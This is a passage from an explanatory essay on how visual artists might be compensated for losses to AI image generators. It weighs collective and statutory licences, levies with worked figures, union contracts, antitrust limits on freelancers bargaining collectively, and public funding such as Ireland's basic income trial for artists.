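Economists may prefer a fixed payment for reasons that have little to do with artists' losses. *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament, compares requiring permission, allowing an opt-out and setting a licence by law. According to PYMNTS, a trade news site, the study favours "a statutory license with a modest royalty" and estimates the benefit at about $14 billion a year more than the next best option. That figure is the gain to society as a whole, including AI companies and their customers, rather than the amount artists would receive.

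### Whether collective licensing is feasible

A collective licence could save a developer from negotiating with millions of artists. The law professor Pamela Samuelson assessed the idea in July 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the same issue of the journal, summarises her conclusion: large publishers may manage to sell training licences, but the cost of arranging them for individual authors is so high that collective licensing is infeasible without some intervention. She also examines levies and payments fixed by law, which raise difficult problems of their own.

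*Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, by Stephens, discusses an earlier article in which Samuelson listed some of these problems. A licence would have to cover every kind of work and potentially billions of creators. Someone would have to set a price and decide what to do about works whose owners nobody can find. Administration might use up much of the money, and developers could train in countries that charge nothing.

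Stephens thinks negotiators can solve these problems. He points out that collecting societies already license many kinds of copying, and suggests that a work's existing revenue could be a rough guide to its share. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, also argue that collecting societies are "uniquely equipped" to help creators earn money from AI. Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences. Both replies predate Samuelson's *PNAS* article, so they address her general argument but not its details.

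Experience so far supports Samuelson on individual creators. Kluwer Copyright Blog reports that the Swedish music society STIM launched a collective AI licence in September 2025 and that a British licensing body has announced one for training. But a survey of EU governments found that collective licences for training remain rare. A voluntary scheme covers only people who know about it and sign up, and independent artists often lack the time to do so.

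An extended collective licence would cover everyone in a field unless they opted out, so artists would not have to sign up individually. Spain proposed one for AI but withdrew it after many copyright owners objected. According to the second part of Kluwer Copyright Blog's analysis, unless EU law changes, such a licence would apply only to works whose owners had already opted out of free training. An artist who objected to all training would therefore have to opt out of both free training and the licence.

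Removing the right to refuse altogether, as India's plan would, may breach international copyright treaties. These allow exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal use of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. A payment could reduce the harm, but a licence covering almost every work on the internet may not count as a special case. Kluwer Copyright Blog concludes that a licence narrow enough to pass this test would probably give developers too little legal certainty.

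Leaving everything to private deals also risks favouring the largest AI companies. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that a standard licence would keep the market open to others. The added competition could make AI pictures cheaper, which would not help Brandt.

Kaptur's *The Licensing Mirage* notes that developers kept no reliable record of which pictures went into older models, so a collecting society for visual artists would have to divide any money it collected by estimating each creator's share of the market. The law professor Matthew Sag argues more broadly that collective compensation cannot work at the scale of the internet. But societies have paid artists for photocopying for decades without knowing exactly which pages people copied. Rough shares can therefore work, though they will favour people who already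 publish a lot.

The law also has to specify who is entitled to the payment. If it goes to the rights holder, the greeting-card company will collect the money for the 60 pictures Brandt made as its employee. A legislature could instead give creators a share they cannot sign away, as EU law does for authors when others rent out their films and recordings. According to Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI*, copyright reform is unlikely to do much for creative workers while copyright markets favour large corporations.

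### What a levy could pay each artist

Suppose an image generator earns $2 billion a year in a country with 250,000 professional visual artists, and the law sets a levy of 5%. The levy raises $100 million. If administration takes 15%, $85 million remains, or $340 for each artist.

That is much more than the $16 a year Brandt might get from Adobe, partly because the levy is divided among people rather than two billion pictures. But it would replace only about 3% of the $10,640 a year she lost in the earlier example. If all 250,000 artists had lost that much, their losses would total $2.66 billion a year, more than the generator earns.

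Paying fewer artists would make each payment much larger. In the Japanese survey described earlier, about a tenth of creatives had lost income to AI. If the fund paid only a tenth of the artists, each would receive $3,400, almost a third of Brandt's loss. Paying every artist that much would require raising the levy from 5% to 50%.

Many generators are also part of a larger product. If a customer pays $20 a month for a chatbot that writes, programs and draws, the law has to specify how much of that counts as income from pictures. A levy on the whole $20 would raise more, but writers, musicians and programmers would also have a claim to it.

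### Charging generators trained on cleared pictures

A levy could also apply to generators trained only on licensed or public-domain pictures. An infringement claim depends on what a developer copied, so it cannot cover images generated without using unlicensed work, but a levy can be based on the sale of those images. The German law professor Josef Drexl has proposed a levy of this kind. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, it would not matter to him whether AI output was identical to human works or merely displaced them.

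Such a levy would compensate artists for displacement without preventing much of it. If Brandt's publisher generated 600 pictures at four cents each to replace her six covers, it would spend $24, and a 5% levy would add $1.20. The charge would have to be hundreds of dollars per cover to make the publisher hire her again, and that would also price out people who would never have commissioned an artist.

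Revenue is also a poor measure of the damage. If competition halved the price of generated pictures, artists would probably lose more work while the levy raised less from each picture. A fixed charge per picture would avoid this problem. One cent on each of 20 billion pictures would raise $200 million, although users would also pay for every failed attempt.

Developers who already follow the law have reason to object to a levy. Bria shares its revenue with the owners of its training pictures, so it would pay twice unless the law gave it credit for its licences. A company that trained only on pictures from 1905 could ask why it owed living artists anything, since the makers of other labour-saving machines do not usually compensate the workers they replace. A legislature could answer that society wants people to keep making art, but that would also justify paying artists out of general taxes.

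Payment is harder to collect when a model's weights are published. Someone who runs F Lite at home buys no pictures, so there is no sale to tax. The levy on phones covers private copying by charging for the device, but scientists and people who play video games would also have to pay a similar levy on graphics chips.

*Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more precise payment, proposed by the economist Joshua Gans in a plan published in October 2026. AI companies could train without permission, and creators could no longer claim statutory damages for training copies. But creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover the profits they would have made if the AI had never existed. Brandt would have a claim for the hedgehog under this plan, though she has none under copyright law.

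But she would have to prove her loss. Brinsa objects that someone whose income has already fallen may be unable to pay for the expert evidence. An economist's fee could easily use up an award of $10,640. Gans's plan could therefore leave many people who deserve compensation unpaid, while a levy with rough shares pays some who don't deserve it.

The way a levy is shared could also affect sales. In the model by Luo and colleagues, a stock platform that pays creators for training data no longer needs to protect their sales. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 30% of AI revenue went into a fund that paid the two creators even if they left the platform. The platform would still have to protect the weaker creator's sales to keep her pictures. Under the model's formulas, she would keep 20% of buyers instead of losing them all. Her income would be about 0.066, compared with 0.100 when the platform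 pays for her data and 0.024 without payment.

### What screenwriters and animation artists won

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American screenwriters, won limits on AI in September 2023 after a strike of almost five months. The contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, and required them to disclose when material they gave a writer came from AI. Slater highlights a further term that stopped studios from paying a writer less because AI had produced the first draft. The guild did not win a ban on using scripts to train AI, but it reserved the right to argue that such training was unlawful or broke the contract.

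The Animation Guild represents storyboard artists, character designers and background painters, mainly in Los Angeles, so its contract matters more directly to visual artists. Its members approved new terms in December 2024, with about three quarters in favour. Studios must notify artists when requiring them to use generative AI, and must discuss its use if asked. They can still require it, though, and the contract guarantees no minimum number of jobs. Some members of the union's negotiating committee opposed the deal because they thought its AI protections were too weak.

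These terms bind employers whatever the model was trained on. If Disney gives its animators a version of Firefly trained on Disney's own drawings, nobody can sue over the training, but Disney must still notify and consult the artists covered by the contract. A stronger contract could set minimum crew sizes or require severance pay, which copyright law could not do even if artists won every lawsuit.

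A union contract covers only the companies that have signed it and the people they employ. A studio can move work to a country where the union has no members, or start fewer projects that need large crews. The terms also expire. The screenwriters' 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026, and the animation contract runs until 31 July 2027. The main Hollywood contracts due for renewal in 2026 covered writers, actors and directors, so that round of bargaining did not reopen the animation artists' terms. When the animation artists next negotiate, image generators will be much better than in 2024, and the artists may find it harder to threaten a strike.

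### Why most illustrators cannot bargain this way

The technology writer Molly White argued in a 2024 essay that copyright treats creative workers as small businesses, and that labour rights would protect them better. But American law does treat most illustrators as small businesses. Brandt works for many clients and has no employer a union could negotiate with.

If 500 self-employed illustrators agreed to charge at least $900 a cover, or to refuse work from any publisher that used AI, they could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from fixing prices or organising boycotts. Congress exempted ordinary union activity, but courts have generally limited the exemption to employees. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., had taken part in an illegal boycott by refusing court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees.

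Antitrust law may be starting to let some independent contractors bargain collectively. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could jointly refuse to race to demand better pay, even if they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about their labour. Illustrators could argue that their commissions are also labour, but they usually sell the client a picture or the right to use one, which looks more like selling a product. Few freelancers would want to risk an antitrust case to test the argument.

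Being an employee therefore lets an artist bargain through a union but gives the employer ownership of the work she does for the job. Brandt could have joined a union when she worked for the greeting-card company, but the company owned her pictures. As a freelancer, she owns her 400 paintings and has to negotiate alone.

Freelancers can still campaign together for new laws, publish model contracts and share information about clients, as long as they do not agree on prices. Each can also ask a publisher to promise not to put her paintings into a generator. That promise would protect the paintings she delivers, but the publisher could still use a generator to make its next cover.

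*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) urges creative workers to form joint ventures that would negotiate with AI companies over training rights. A 1979 US Supreme Court ruling provides some precedent. It held that a collective licence for music was not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because buyers gained from getting millions of songs in one deal. An illustrators' group could try to sell a training licence for existing paintings on the same basis, but it probably could not bargain over the terms of future commissions.

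Canada and the European Union give self-employed artists more freedom to bargain collectively than the United States does. In 2014 Canada's Supreme Court confirmed that associations of visual artists could bargain with the National Gallery over minimum fees for showing existing works, under a law that covers self-employed artists' dealings with federal institutions. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines saying it would not use competition law against certain collective agreements by self-employed people, including those who depend on one client for at least half their income. Brandt would not meet that condition, because she has many small clients. However, the guidelines also cover authors who bargain collectively for fair pay under the 2019 copyright directive, so a European illustrator may have a legal option that an American one lacks.

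### Public money for artists

Governments can also support artists directly, regardless of copyright, training data or whether AI caused their losses, but this support depends on the government's budget. Slater suggests grants to artists and money for performance spaces and exhibition halls. In a trial that began in 2022, Ireland paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year. It chose them at random from eligible applicants and later decided to make the scheme permanent. If the $85 million from the earlier levy example funded similar payments of $17,000 a year, it would support 5,000 of the 250,000 artists.
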